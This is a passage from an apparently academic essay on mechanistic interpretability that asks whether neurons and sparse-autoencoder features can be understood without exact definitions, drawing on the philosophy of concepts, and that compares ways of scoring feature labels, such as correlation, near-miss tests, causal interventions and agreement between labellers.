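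People may fail to sort new cases because they haven't noticed what connects the members of a category. Children, pets, jewellery and photograph albums, an example from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, seem a jumble until somebody explains that they are things to save from a burning house. Failure to sort new cases is therefore weak evidence of a jumble, but success with a kind of case that people haven't seen before is strong evidence against one.

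Sometimes the missing clue is trivial. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) looked at GPT-2 neurons that track particular words and found that 67.3 per cent of them ignored which sense the word had. Such a neuron might respond to river banks and to savings banks, which have little in common except the word "bank". The usual measures of polysemanticity tend to flag these neurons, though their inputs share a property that anyone can check. (The 67.3 per cent is a share of word-tracking neurons, not of all polysemantic ones.)

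How interpretable a neuron looks also depends on which prompts researchers examine, as testingthewaters (2026) argues in reply to Goodfire in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. The cat-and-car neuron would look more like a jumble in a set of pictures without flames or fireboats, and like an ordinary cat neuron in a set without cars.

### How the network uses a neuron

Another approach is to group examples by what the network does with them, regardless of what they look like. Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons activate a neuron and which later ones use its output, then group occasions with similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

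The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that similarity alone doesn't hold a concept together. They said people also need an explanation of why its members belong together, such as that they are all things to save from a fire. A neuron's role in the network may explain why the things it responds to belong together.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, concentrate on a neuron's output. Each time a neuron is active, it adds the same list of numbers, w, to the model's running total, multiplied by the strength of its activity (with the sign reversed if the activity is negative). They worked out which words this addition makes more likely. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for prompts about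 the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention John.

Passages about password-cracking and passages from the Gospels seem unrelated as inputs, but they share the same next word. This is good evidence that looking only at inputs makes neurons seem more polysemantic than they are. It doesn't show that 99 per cent of neurons respond to a natural category, because a network can produce the same output for very different inputs.

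A feature with several uses isn't necessarily a jumble either. Leiphone reports a second case that Cammarata reinterpreted, a group of supposed dog neurons that also carried information about cars. He now thinks they detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera. The dog circuit and the car circuit both use their output, but the neurons detect the same thing in each case. People likewise use the same concept GAME when they buy a present and when they place a bet.

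### Where the exceptions fall

A family usually has doubtful cases at the edge. People argue about whether a marathon is a game, but not about whether chess is. A neuron's activity can weaken toward the edge in the same way. Cammarata describes one that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period, much as people are more willing to call a chair furniture than a bookend.

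If the exceptions are instead among the most typical members, either the category is wrong or something is interfering with it. Feature absorption can make a feature for words beginning with "sta" miss "state", even though "state" is as good an example as "station". When a feature misses typical members, researchers should therefore look for another feature that covers them before calling the category a jumble.

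The test also requires a central example, which a jumble may not have. If the cat-and-car neuron responds to two unrelated things, its activity should fall separately as cats become less cat-like and as cars become less car-like, and an average of a cat and a car would not be a central example of anything. If the neuron detects V shapes, its activity should fall as the cats' faces and the cars' bonnets become rounder, however typical the cat or car is.

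### GAME and "cat face or car front"

The four tests give these predictions. The last two columns are rival accounts of the same neuron:

| Test | GAME | Cat or car, as two jobs | Cat or car, as a V shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Clusters with many games between them | Two clusters with a gap | Foxes, flames and water jets fill the gap |
| A kind held back | People mostly recognise it | Cats give no clue to cars | People who notice the outline predict flames |
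| Use | Several uses of one concept | Separate uses for cats and cars | Later layers use the outline in both |
| Exceptions | Races and gambling, at the edge | Poor cats and poor cars, at two edges | Rounded cats and cars |

GAME and the two-job neuron differ most clearly when we hold back one kind of member and ask a learner to predict it from the rest. They also differ in how much it matters if we replace one kind with another. If superposition put cats and cars together, we could replace the cars with teapots and the set would be no less orderly. But if we replaced card games with combination locks, the remaining games would help a learner much less in predicting what else belonged.

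The tests can give conflicting results for the V-shape account. A fox and a fireboat's jet have little in common by ordinary standards, so a clustering program would find a jumble if it compared the pictures by subject, but a single category if it compared their outlines. How the network uses the neuron could show which standard applies, but only for that network. People who sort pictures by subject would still be right that cats and cars are different kinds of thing.

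GAME could fail the test of use if a network had one circuit for sport and another for gambling. The "John" neuron passes that test, although its inputs fall into separate clusters. When the tests disagree like this, "polysemantic" is too coarse a word. Labeling the John neuron by both its mixed inputs and its single output is more accurate than classifying it as one thing or two.

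## Does the demand for definitions ask more of features than human concepts can meet?

A researcher who knows which inputs activate the "John" neuron, and which word the neuron makes more likely, has explained it fairly well without defining it. People can't define "game" or "furniture" either, yet nobody concludes that they don't know what games and furniture are. The definitional standard, by which nobody yet understands the neuron, is therefore one that people don't meet themselves. The parity argument is a defence of inexact labels on the grounds that people and machines should be treated equally.

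### The argument and its critics

1. Most human concepts have no definition.
2. People nonetheless understand these concepts and communicate them to one another.
3. Understanding a concept therefore doesn't require a definition of it.
4. Understanding a feature requires no more than understanding a concept does.
5. The lack of a definition therefore doesn't show that nobody understands a feature.

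If the argument is sound, we can't conclude that nobody understands a feature just because nobody can define it. But the argument doesn't show that anybody does understand the feature, or that its label is any good.

The argument needs only one concept that people understand but can't define. Pitt, who defends definitions and would deny that most concepts lack them, accepts that "blue" has no definition. Socrates would have denied that people understand what they can't define, since he took Euthyphro's failure to define piety as a sign that Euthyphro didn't know what piety was. Few people today would agree with him, because by that standard hardly anyone understands "paint".

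The comparison between features and concepts is easier to attack. Leo Gao, who asked for necessary and sufficient explanations of features, could accept all of the argument's claims about people. He was proposing a way to judge autoencoders, and engineers often expect more of an instrument than of a person. Nobody would accept a bathroom scale that was only as accurate as people's guesses about each other's weight. This is a demand for reliability, not understanding, and the parity argument doesn't address it. Other critics deny that features are enough like concepts for the comparison to work.

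### Understanding somebody else's concepts

When Wittgenstein's teacher says "This and similar things are called 'games'", the learner has to work out what counts as similar. The learner usually succeeds because he and the teacher speak the same language, grew up among the same kinds of things and had similar training. A network may share little of this background with the person reading a feature's label, so the reader may misjudge what else the label covers.

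A researcher also has a different task from a child who understands "game" and uses the word, because the researcher must describe a feature from outside, as a linguist describes a foreign language. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) compares this task with a problem the philosopher David Lewis set in 1974, which was how to get from all the physical facts about a man called Karl to what Karl believes, wants and means. Chalmers adds that some of the results may not be expressible in either our language or the subject's, in which case we would need new notation.

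In *Position: We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts. They treat interpretability as a communication problem and recommend inventing words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines.

Behaviour alone may not settle what a foreign word means. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "cold", which might express a temperature, a discomfort or a metaphor. What an investigator can find out depends on the tests available. Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look and weigh the same, but a magnet can tell them apart. Joshi and colleagues also warn that people tend to see their own concepts in alien material. People did this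 with topic models, programs that sort documents by the words they contain, when they gave meaningful labels to arbitrary clusters.

The label of one Llama 3.1 feature, "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", is misleading. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports that the feature is inactive on the word "coffee" by itself and active mainly on what follows "cup of" or "drank", including "poison". Someone extending the series "wine, coffee" would think of tea or beer rather than poison.

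One reply is that language models learn from human writing, so they are not completely foreign to us. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a conjecture that all neural systems develop the same concepts once they are large enough, perhaps only if they share an environment or a task. If so, the problem should shrink as models grow. But other researchers expect features to become harder to interpret in larger models, and it would be rash to base the parity argument on either prediction.

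A better reply is that people often understand concepts they don't share. A visitor to Bambrough's islanders can learn what they mean by "boat-building trees" and show it by picking out the same trees they would. People can also learn concepts from machines. Joshi and colleagues cite a study in which chess grandmasters improved by learning concepts that researchers had extracted from a chess program. And if Marti and her colleagues are right, people share their concepts less fully than they suppose.

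The objection doesn't bring back the need for definitions, because a definition is made of words, and the reader must fill the gaps in those too. It does mean that somebody has to check whether a loose label for a feature has been understood, whereas between people we can reasonably assume that a loose word has been understood until something goes wrong.

### Detectors and concepts

A label may describe what a feature does without describing a concept. A smoke alarm sounds for house fires, burnt toast and sometimes the steam from a shower. "Fire" is a poor description of when it sounds but a good description of what it signals. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction using two terms from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle is the internal signal, such as a direction in a network's activations, and the content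 is what it stands for. They point out that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both.

The definitional standard treats a label as a description of a feature's behaviour, so every false alarm counts against the label. Theories of concepts are about content and have to allow for false alarms. On Fodor's theory, for instance, a person who mistakes a horse for a cow is still thinking about cows. The parity argument gives no reason for moving from a claim about content, that GAME has no definition, to a claim about behaviour, that a feature has no exact label.

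Philosophers disagree about what gives a signal its content, such as what makes it stand for cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Chalmers writes that most theories appeal to information (what the signal correlates with) or use (what the signal leads the system to do). Many philosophers now think a full theory needs both. Researchers can study a feature's information by looking at what activates it, and its use by changing it and watching the output.

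In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Raphael Ronge, Markus Maier and Frederick Eberhardt examined both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. A feature in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 was labelled "references to coffee" but was also active on "coffin". This could have been a false alarm, so the researchers tested the feature's effect on the start of a sentence about a funeral, where five people lowered something. The model normally went on to write about a coffin, but when they suppressed the feature it used words such as "casket" instead. Suppressing a feature for coffee shouldn't have this effect, so the feature apparently stands for the letters "coff". Another feature, supposedly for Morocco, was active on "morsel" and "morals", and steering it affected words containing "mor" in general.

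Ronge and colleagues think such cases undermine the claim that autoencoders extract features akin to human concepts. The cases do undermine that claim for these two features, but both features are understandable. The description "the letters 'coff'" is shorter and more exact than any existing description of coffee.

Ronge and colleagues also find a tension in Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's researchers distinguish features from human concepts and admit that some features may not be interpretable, yet their programme depends on features matching human concepts. Ronge and colleagues say it is consistent to hold that many features match concepts and some don't, but they object that researchers need a way to tell which are which, and that a feature's description doesn't provide one.

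Chalmers doubts that all interpretable features are concepts in the philosopher's sense. The features for Rwanda and the Golden Gate Bridge may well be. But Anthropic also found a feature that is active when the model is being sycophantic, and a person can flatter someone without having the concept FLATTERY. Chalmers suggests that other features may correspond to whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, or to attitudes, such as being uncertain. A theory of how a concept like GAME applies to its instances does little to explain these features.

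Barez and colleagues allow a concept to be any coherent, reusable unit of information in a network, whether or not it has a natural human description. This sensibly avoids assuming that networks use human categories, but it doesn't settle whether features lack definitions as most human concepts do. The evidence that concepts lack definitions came from human concepts, mostly ones expressed by single words, and it doesn't automatically extend to everything called a concept.

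The parity argument would be almost unnecessary if features were primitives, the simple parts from which a model composes the meanings of words, because even the classical theory lets primitives go without definitions. An autoencoder rebuilds each activation by adding features together, so perhaps they are such parts. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, rejects this inference with an analogy. Suppose someone prints each English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. Strips from one word will often help to rebuild another, but the strips are not parts of the words' meanings.

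The features that Grindrod examined don't look much like units of meaning either. Four features of a small model were noticeably active on the word "growing" in the first paragraph of *Moby-Dick*. People had labelled them as responding to "grow" and "grown", to words ending in "-ing", to words that predict "me" or "myself" (with a question mark), and to verbs about the body. The feature for "grow" was by far the most active, but its label explains little about what "growing" means. A random sample of 25 features from Gemma-2-2B included one for salt, one for roofs, and one for aviation regulations and pilots' credentials.

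The parity argument can survive without the claim that features are concepts, because people also understand behaviour that they can't describe exactly. A dog's owner may know that it barks at strangers, the doorbell and most other dogs, and may be right nearly every time, without being able to list exactly when it barks. We would still say that she understands her dog's barking. This comparison is sounder than the one with GAME, but it makes the dispute about concepts much less relevant. It also means that if a label only describes when a feature is active, we can't dismiss the coffins as errors in the feature.

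### Exact rules that nobody can read

It isn't quite true that features lack definitions. Zhang and colleagues set out the rule for a standard autoencoder. Each feature has a weight w for every number in the activation x, plus a constant c, and it is active exactly when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ + c > 0

Suppose an activation has two numbers, the weights are 2 and –1, and the constant is –3. The activation (3, 1) gives 6 – 1 – 3 = 2, so the feature is active. The activation (2, 2) gives 4 – 2 – 3 = –1, so the feature is inactive. The extra condition in a Top-K autoencoder makes the rule longer but no less exact. To apply the rule to a text, a researcher runs the model on the text up to the relevant layer and then does the calculation.

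This condition is necessary and sufficient, and it has no borderline cases. So people who ask for definitions of features must want a condition that is not only exact but also one a person can read and apply to a text. In his account of an autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, Chalmers supposes for illustration that each activation has 10,000 numbers. Nobody could learn from a list of 10,000 weights that a feature has to do with bridges.

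People are in a similar position. A complete account of someone's brain would presumably determine when she would call a thing furniture, but it wouldn't explain what "furniture" means. Psychologists could also draw a sharp line for a human category, for instance by admitting everything above a typicality of about 5.1, where Hampton's curve predicts that half of the answers will be "yes". That rule would be as sharp as a feature's threshold, but it would explain the word no better than the threshold explains the feature.

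Features still differ from human concepts in a way that favours the critics. A feature always gives the same result for the same activation, so there is a fact about whether it is active on a given text. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students changed their minds about whether bookends are furniture, and there may be no fact that settles the question. Wittgenstein could say that a sharp boundary for "game" would be a new boundary and not the one he had always meant, but a feature's boundary is already sharp. An exact label for a feature may be impossible to give in a few words, but asking for one isn't confused in the way that asking for the exact edge of FURNITURE may be.

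However, this exactness is specific to a particular autoencoder. Ronge and colleagues describe how Anthropic found one feature for San Francisco in an autoencoder with a million features, two in one with four million, and eleven in one with 34 million. Each of the fourteen has its own exact rule. Williams and colleagues question the common assumption that a network has one true division into parts. They think researchers should judge a division by how well it helps them understand, predict and change the system. If so, an exact label for one of the eleven features would describe part of one useful division of the network without showing that other divisions were wrong.

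### Vagueness and error

A label is vague about an input if competent readers disagree or waver over whether it fits. It is in error if they agree that it fits but the feature is inactive, or agree that it doesn't fit but the feature is active. The label "furniture" is vague about bookends, while the label "references to coffee" is in error if the feature is active on coffins. The parity argument, that features shouldn't have to meet a stricter standard than human concepts, excuses only vagueness. People don't hesitate over coffins just because they can't define COFFEE, so the difficulty of defining it doesn't excuse the error.

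Suppose a feature is active on 100 passages. Readers agree that its label fits 70 of them and doesn't fit 20, and they disagree about the other 10. The label's recall is between 0.70 and 0.80, depending on how the doubtful cases are counted. A defender of loose labels may fairly use the higher figure, but the vagueness of human concepts can't justify one above 0.80, because readers agree that the label doesn't fit 20 of the passages.

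Much of the measured misfit between labels and features looks like error. The neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday", a clear case of the concept, and the letter test used a concept with no borderline cases. Ronge and colleagues found a more extreme example in a feature labelled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts", which is active on 96.67 per cent of tokens. Even if one token in a hundred concerned climate change, the label's recall would be about 0.01.

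Some mismatches are harder to classify. The most reliable coffee feature that Ronge and colleagues studied, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and more active on more relevant text. It was not active on "portafilter", "crema" or "ristretto". A portafilter, the handled part of an espresso machine that holds the coffee, may or may not count as a "related term". A ristretto is a kind of coffee, so missing it is an error, but many people applying the label would make the same error.

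A defender of inexact labels can reply that useful generalisations can have clear exceptions. "Birds fly" is worth knowing even though penguins are clearly birds. Likewise, a label may tell people something true about a feature that is sometimes active in cases the label doesn't cover. This reply is right, and it defends many labels better than the parity argument does. But it doesn't rely on the claim that concepts lack definitions, and it depends on how many exceptions there are and which cases they are, since "birds fly" would be of little use if robins and sparrows didn't fly.

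Vagueness can also be a problem. FURNITURE is vague at its edges but clearly includes chairs and other central cases, whereas some feature labels are vague even about their central cases. Ronge and colleagues took five coffee features from one layer, with labels such as "references to coffee and coffee-related experiences" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". For each label, they chose ten words or phrases that should suit it best. The matching feature responded most strongly in only two of the five cases. After adjusting for differences in scale, the researchers found that the terms for cultural significance activated the general coffee feature about four times as strongly as the cultural significance feature. The vagueness of human concepts doesn't excuse such labels, because they fail to distinguish the features they are supposed to distinguish.

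### What the argument leaves to prove

We have evidence that people understand their concepts because we can watch them buy furniture, teach games to children and correct each other's mistakes. We start with no such evidence for a feature. Joshi and colleagues report that labels can get high scores even on random structure, so a plausible label and a good score don't guarantee that there was anything to understand. They also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They note that an automated label that predicts when a feature is active doesn't establish what the feature does in the network.

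So the parity argument can defend a feature's label only after other evidence shows that the label works. If people can use the label to recognise new cases, and changing the feature has the effects they expect, then the lack of a definition is no reason to deny that they understand the feature. Failing either test is a more serious problem than lacking a definition. Treating people and machines alike also means holding labels to the standards we apply to ordinary words, including agreement about the clear cases.

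Even labels that met the definitional standard wouldn't be enough for understanding a model. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts KILL and HUMANS are both active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". An auditor with exact labels for both concepts still couldn't tell which, or whether the model held the thought as a goal, a belief or a supposition. A researcher who had to choose would do better to study how the model combines the two features than to make their labels exact.

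## What standard could replace definitions?

If a good label doesn't have to fit all and only the inputs that activate its feature, researchers need another way to tell good labels from bad ones. Accuracy can't be the only test, because a complete list of a feature's inputs is perfectly accurate and explains very little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, drew on the philosophy of science to list qualities that make one explanation of a neural network better than another. They think three of these matter most when choosing between explanations: simplicity, success on new data (which they call fruitfulness) and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise

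log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. By this measure, 'except "state"' is a worthwhile addition to the label 'words that start with "sta"', but a hundredth exception to "starts with b" is not, because it would correct almost nothing. The formula doesn't yet give actual scores, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the right measure of simplicity as an open question. Researchers who want to score labels now have to use narrower tests.

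### Predicting how strongly a feature responds

A label can be right about where a feature is most active and roughly right about where its activity fades. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes a general way to give a label credit for both. For each input, researchers record how strongly the feature responds and how well the label fits, for instance as the share of people who say it fits. They then compare the two lists of numbers. The methods of 19 earlier studies fit this scheme and differ mainly in the formula for the comparison.

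Comparing a feature's strength with the share of people who apply a label suits concepts with blurred edges. Suppose everyone calls a chair furniture, half of people call bookends furniture, and nobody calls a cucumber furniture. If a feature's strength is 10 on chairs, 5 on bookends and 0 on cucumbers, it correlates perfectly with how many people use the label "furniture". On a yes-or-no test, half of the speakers would count bookends as an error whether or not the feature was active on them.

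The choice of formula matters. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 formulas. They made a correct label too narrow by randomly removing half of the inputs it fitted, and too broad by adding an equal number of wrong ones. A sound formula should give a lower score each time, but only correlation, F1 and three related measures reliably did. Balanced accuracy, which failed, averages the share of activating inputs that the label fits and the share of other inputs that it excludes. Suppose a feature is active on 10 inputs out of 10,000, and its label fits those 10 and 10 others. Balanced accuracy is 0.9995, although half of what the label fits is wrong, while F1 is 0.67. Boggust and colleagues calculate their detection scores as balanced accuracy, so a high detection score is weak evidence that a label isn't too broad.

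Even correlation failed when half of the test inputs were those that activated the feature most strongly, as in OpenAI's scoring of GPT-2 neurons. The researchers think this explains why Huang and her colleagues found poor labels among those OpenAI scored highest. They also tested how reliably each formula ranked correct labels above wrong ones, using neurons whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88 and F1 0.81, but correlation with OpenAI's sampling method scored only 0.66.

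Human ratings for every input are expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that rating one label of one neuron on a full set of images would cost about $600. By choosing the most informative images and combining ratings better, they scored 1,000 neuron-label pairs for $720. They compared five ways of labelling neurons in two image networks. The best method had an average correlation of only 0.19, and the other four had between 0.12 and 0.16, though careless ratings probably lowered all these figures. The best method was also the only one designed to describe a neuron's whole range of activity, not just its strongest responses.

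A feature's strength may also vary for reasons unrelated to how well its label fits. The feature for days of the week responded more strongly to full sentences than to "Monday" alone, but "Monday" is as much a day of the week in either case. Researchers also have to decide which human judgment to use. People rate 400 as a better even number than 798, although they know both are even. If a feature responded more strongly to 400, its strength would match people's ratings of typicality but not their judgments of membership.

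### Near misses

In a near-miss test, a reader of the label writes an input that should activate the feature, then changes it just enough that it shouldn't. For the label "times followed by p.m.", the reader might write "We left at 7 p.m." and then "We left at 7". The researchers run both through the model. This test can expose irrelevant details in a label as well as missing ones, because readers will base their near misses on whatever the label makes seem important.

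Boggust and colleagues used a version of this test when they compared their notation with English labels, but they did not score how close each near miss was to a match. "The cat is asleep" would have scored as well as "expected by" as a near miss for "expected to", provided that neither phrase activated the feature. A stricter version could let people change only one word.

Some readers would predict well without a label, because they are good at guessing or the feature is obvious from the examples. Barez and colleagues recommend measuring an explanation's usefulness as the share of correct predictions by people who have seen it, minus the share by people who haven't. If 70 per cent of people find a real near miss with the label and 60 per cent find one without it, the label has helped by only 10 percentage points.

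Testing a label on near misses can't reveal exceptions that nobody would think to try. Given the label 'words that start with "sta"', a reader would try "star" and "tar", and both would behave as expected. Hardly anyone would try "state", where another feature activates instead. The test shows whether people infer the right boundary from a label, but researchers still need to search ordinary text for exceptions.

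### Changing the feature

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence about a model's internal activity, using the refusal of harmful requests as an example. If some internal activity predicts refusals, researchers can conclude that it contains information about refusal. If changing that activity changes how often the model refuses, they can conclude that it affects refusal under the conditions they tested. They need still more evidence to say what change would have made the model refuse a particular request that it answered. A label's score on predicting activity is only the first kind of evidence.

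Barez and colleagues suggest measuring whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, whether it is sufficient, and whether its effect is specific to that behaviour. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions about coffee correctly, but only 20 when researchers suppress a feature labelled "coffee". The feature's necessity is 1 − 20/80, or 0.75. To measure sufficiency, the researchers would suppress everything else and see how many correct answers remain. Specificity is the effect on coffee divided by the total effect on coffee and a set of comparison topics. Accuracy on coffee fell by 0.6, so if it also falls by 0.1 on tea and 0.5 on funerals, specificity is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1 + 0.5), or 0.5. The large effect on funerals would be a reason to suspect that the feature responds to the letters "coff", which also begin "coffin", and not to coffee.

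Researchers can partly automate such tests. Boggust and colleagues had a model continue random text, once with a feature strengthened and once with it suppressed. Another model then judged whether the feature's label matched the continuations.

Causal tests can also identify features that have little effect on a model's output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that some autoencoder features may be like this even though they help to rebuild the model's activations. An accurate label for such a feature could still explain almost nothing about the model's behaviour.

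However, a good label can fail a causal test. Suppose the neuron that is active on full stops makes the model capitalise the next word. Strengthening it needn't produce more full stops, even though its label correctly describes the input. Suppressing a feature may also have no effect because a near-duplicate does the same job. Passing a test on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee passing it on others, and Joshi and colleagues cite circuits that seemed to control a behaviour but proved unreliable on new kinds of text.

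### Agreement between labellers

Researchers can also ask several people or models to label the same feature independently, using different activating examples. If the labels differ, at least some of them probably depend on which examples the labellers saw. Researchers can compare the labels directly or have each labeller mark which new passages should activate the feature.

Agreement between labellers on passages needs to be corrected for chance. Suppose two labellers each mark 2 passages out of 100 but choose different ones. They still agree on 96, because both answered "no" to nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, one of the measures that Barez and colleagues suggest, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). In this example it is about zero.

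Even real agreement is weak evidence that a label is right. Labelling models learn from similar text and usually see a feature's strongest examples, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". Ten labellers could all label it "the word Tom" if every "Tom" they saw followed "Hello". People share assumptions too, and a label they find natural may not describe what the model is doing. Barez and colleagues warn that the field has rewarded explanations more for being persuasive than for being faithful to the model.

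Disagreement is more informative. The experts who used *DECODE* often disagreed about whether a feature had a coherent pattern at all, and a confident label for such a feature deserves suspicion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe two research groups that proposed incompatible mechanisms for how the same model solves a mathematical task. Both explanations seemed valid, so at least one group must have made an error that its own tests did not detect.

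### Stipulation

People can replace a loose concept with an exact one suited to a particular purpose, instead of looking for the loose concept's boundary. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he gave the example of the everyday concept FISH, which used to include whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excluded whales and supported more generalizations about the animals it covered. Carnap thought a replacement should be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful, and as simple as those three requirements allow.

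Law and science routinely stipulate definitions. Hampton recalls serving on a London jury in a trial for receiving stolen goods. The judge told the jurors that they could convict only if they were sure that the accused had the property, that somebody had stolen it earlier, and that the accused knew it was stolen. In 2006, the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto.

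An auditor could likewise stipulate that the label "coffee" covers the drink, the beans and any equipment for making it. "Portafilter", previously a doubtful case of a "related term", would then be clearly included, and a feature that was inactive on it would be in error. The auditor could calculate precision and recall without polling speakers about doubtful cases.

But stipulating an exact meaning for "coffee" only makes it clearer how well the label fits. If the feature is also active on "coffin", agreeing on a meaning doesn't change that. The auditor could instead stipulate a meaning that matches the feature's behaviour, including its activity on "coffin", but that meaning would hardly have the similarity to the everyday concept that Carnap required. A new word would then mislead people less than "coffee" does, though they would have to learn it.

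Stipulated definitions also need interpretation and upkeep. Jurors still have to decide whether the accused "knew" that the goods were stolen. Hampton notes that new inventions, such as electric scooters on city streets, force legislators to update rules, and a stipulated definition of "malicious code" would presumably need updating too. He also observes that a word may have both an exact legal or scientific meaning and a looser everyday one. Someone who reads "coffee" in a list of 100,000 labels will probably assume the everyday meaning unless the list displays the exact one prominently.

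### Human disagreement as a yardstick

Where nobody has stipulated a meaning, speakers will disagree about some inputs, and the feature can't agree with all of them. Researchers could measure this disagreement and allow for it. They would first find how often two competent speakers disagree about whether the label's words fit an input. They would then find how often the feature disagrees with a speaker, treating activity as "yes" and inactivity as "no", and subtract:

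excess disagreement = (feature against speaker) − (speaker against speaker)

If the excess is zero, the feature agrees with speakers as well as they agree with one another, and requiring closer agreement would hold the feature to a stricter standard than people meet.

One could score a label by subtracting how often two speakers disagree about it from how often the feature disagrees with a speaker. This is not an established method, and the figures here are invented to illustrate it. Suppose a feature's label is "furniture". Two speakers differ on 12 of 100 inputs, and the feature differs from a speaker on 14. The excess is 2, so the feature differs from a speaker only slightly more than the speakers differ from each other. Now suppose another feature's label is "starts with b". The speakers agree on all 100 inputs, and the feature differs from them on 30. The excess is 30, and none of it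 can be attributed to vagueness in the label. The second label looks about twice as bad as the first before the subtraction, but its excess is fifteen times as large.

Some inputs affect the excess much more than others. This table shows what happens when a feature is inactive on an input, depending on how many speakers think the label fits:

| Speakers who say the label fits | Two speakers disagree | Feature disagrees with a speaker | Excess |
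|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 32% | 80% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 20% | 32% | 20% | −12% |

An input that divides speakers evenly adds nothing to the excess, because the feature will disagree with half of them whether or not it is active. An error on an input that all speakers agree on counts in full. In the furniture example, suppose 24 inputs divide speakers evenly and speakers agree on the other 76. Two speakers will then differ on about 12 of the 24, as will the feature and any one speaker. The feature's other 2 disagreements must be errors on the 76 clear inputs, perhaps staying inactive on a chair and activating on a cucumber.

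The bottom row of the table shows a weakness in the subtraction. A feature that matches the majority on a doubtful input disagrees with speakers less often than they disagree with each other, so its excess there is negative. Twenty-five such inputs would lower the total by 3, enough to cancel out three missed chairs. Researchers should therefore give disagreements on clear cases more weight than the subtraction does, or count them separately so that nothing can offset them. Clear cases also matter more in practice, because nobody would think to check what the feature does with a chair, while a reader who is unsure whether bookends are furniture has a reason to check them.

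The closest established methods test whether a language model can replace a human annotator, someone who sorts or rates examples for researchers. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) leave out one annotator at a time and compare both that person's answers and the model's with the other annotators' answers. The model passes if it does about as well as the person, or better, in at least half of these comparisons, with some allowance for being cheaper. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) replace one person's answer to each question with the model's and measure how much the panel's agreement falls. They argue that a model's raw score means little alone, because a human annotator wouldn't match the majority perfectly either. With their standard prompt, models passed in 71 of the 201 combinations of model and dataset they tested.

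The test by Omar and colleagues could be adapted to labels by replacing the model's answers with a feature's activity. By default, the test lets disagreement rise by at most 10%. If people's agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall to 0.56. If people's agreement is 0.95, it may fall only to 0.945. These figures assume the panel size for which the researchers set the default. The rule would thus allow a larger drop in agreement for "furniture" than for "starts with b".

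A standard based on disagreement needs careful raters. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested their crowdsourcing method on clear concepts such as "lizard", individual raters were wrong about 13 per cent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, two raters would disagree on about 23 per cent of the pictures, even though none was a borderline case. A feature that was wrong on 13 per cent of the pictures would then have an excess of zero. Researchers could reduce the problem by including questions with undisputed answers and leaving out raters who often get them wrong.

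The yardstick would also make vague labels look too good. Suppose speakers differ on 40 of 100 inputs for the label "things related to culture", and the feature differs from a speaker on 42. The excess is 2, the same as for "furniture", but a reader learns very little from the label about when the feature will be active. Researchers should therefore report both the excess and how much people disagree. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only if people's agreement is at least 0.2, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Feature labels should probably meet a higher minimum, since researchers can usually replace a vague label with a clearer one.

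### How much misfit is acceptable?

How much excess is too much depends on what people will do with the label, so no formula can determine it. Barez and colleagues concede that thresholds for success may lack theoretical grounding. Omar and colleagues let researchers choose how much extra disagreement to accept, and Calderon and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds where the stakes are high.

A researcher exploring a model can accept a lot of misfit, because a label that is too narrow or too broad can still lead her to the right part of the model. If she searches the labels for "coffee" and opens a feature that responds to coffins, she loses a few minutes and may learn something. An excess of 10 or even 20 in 100 could be acceptable, since she will look at the activating examples before she draws any conclusion.

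A safety monitor needs a different standard, because it may act on a feature's activity before anyone looks at the examples. Suppose a company uses a feature labelled "attempts to steal passwords" to check a million conversations, of which 20 contain such an attempt, and has two features to choose from:

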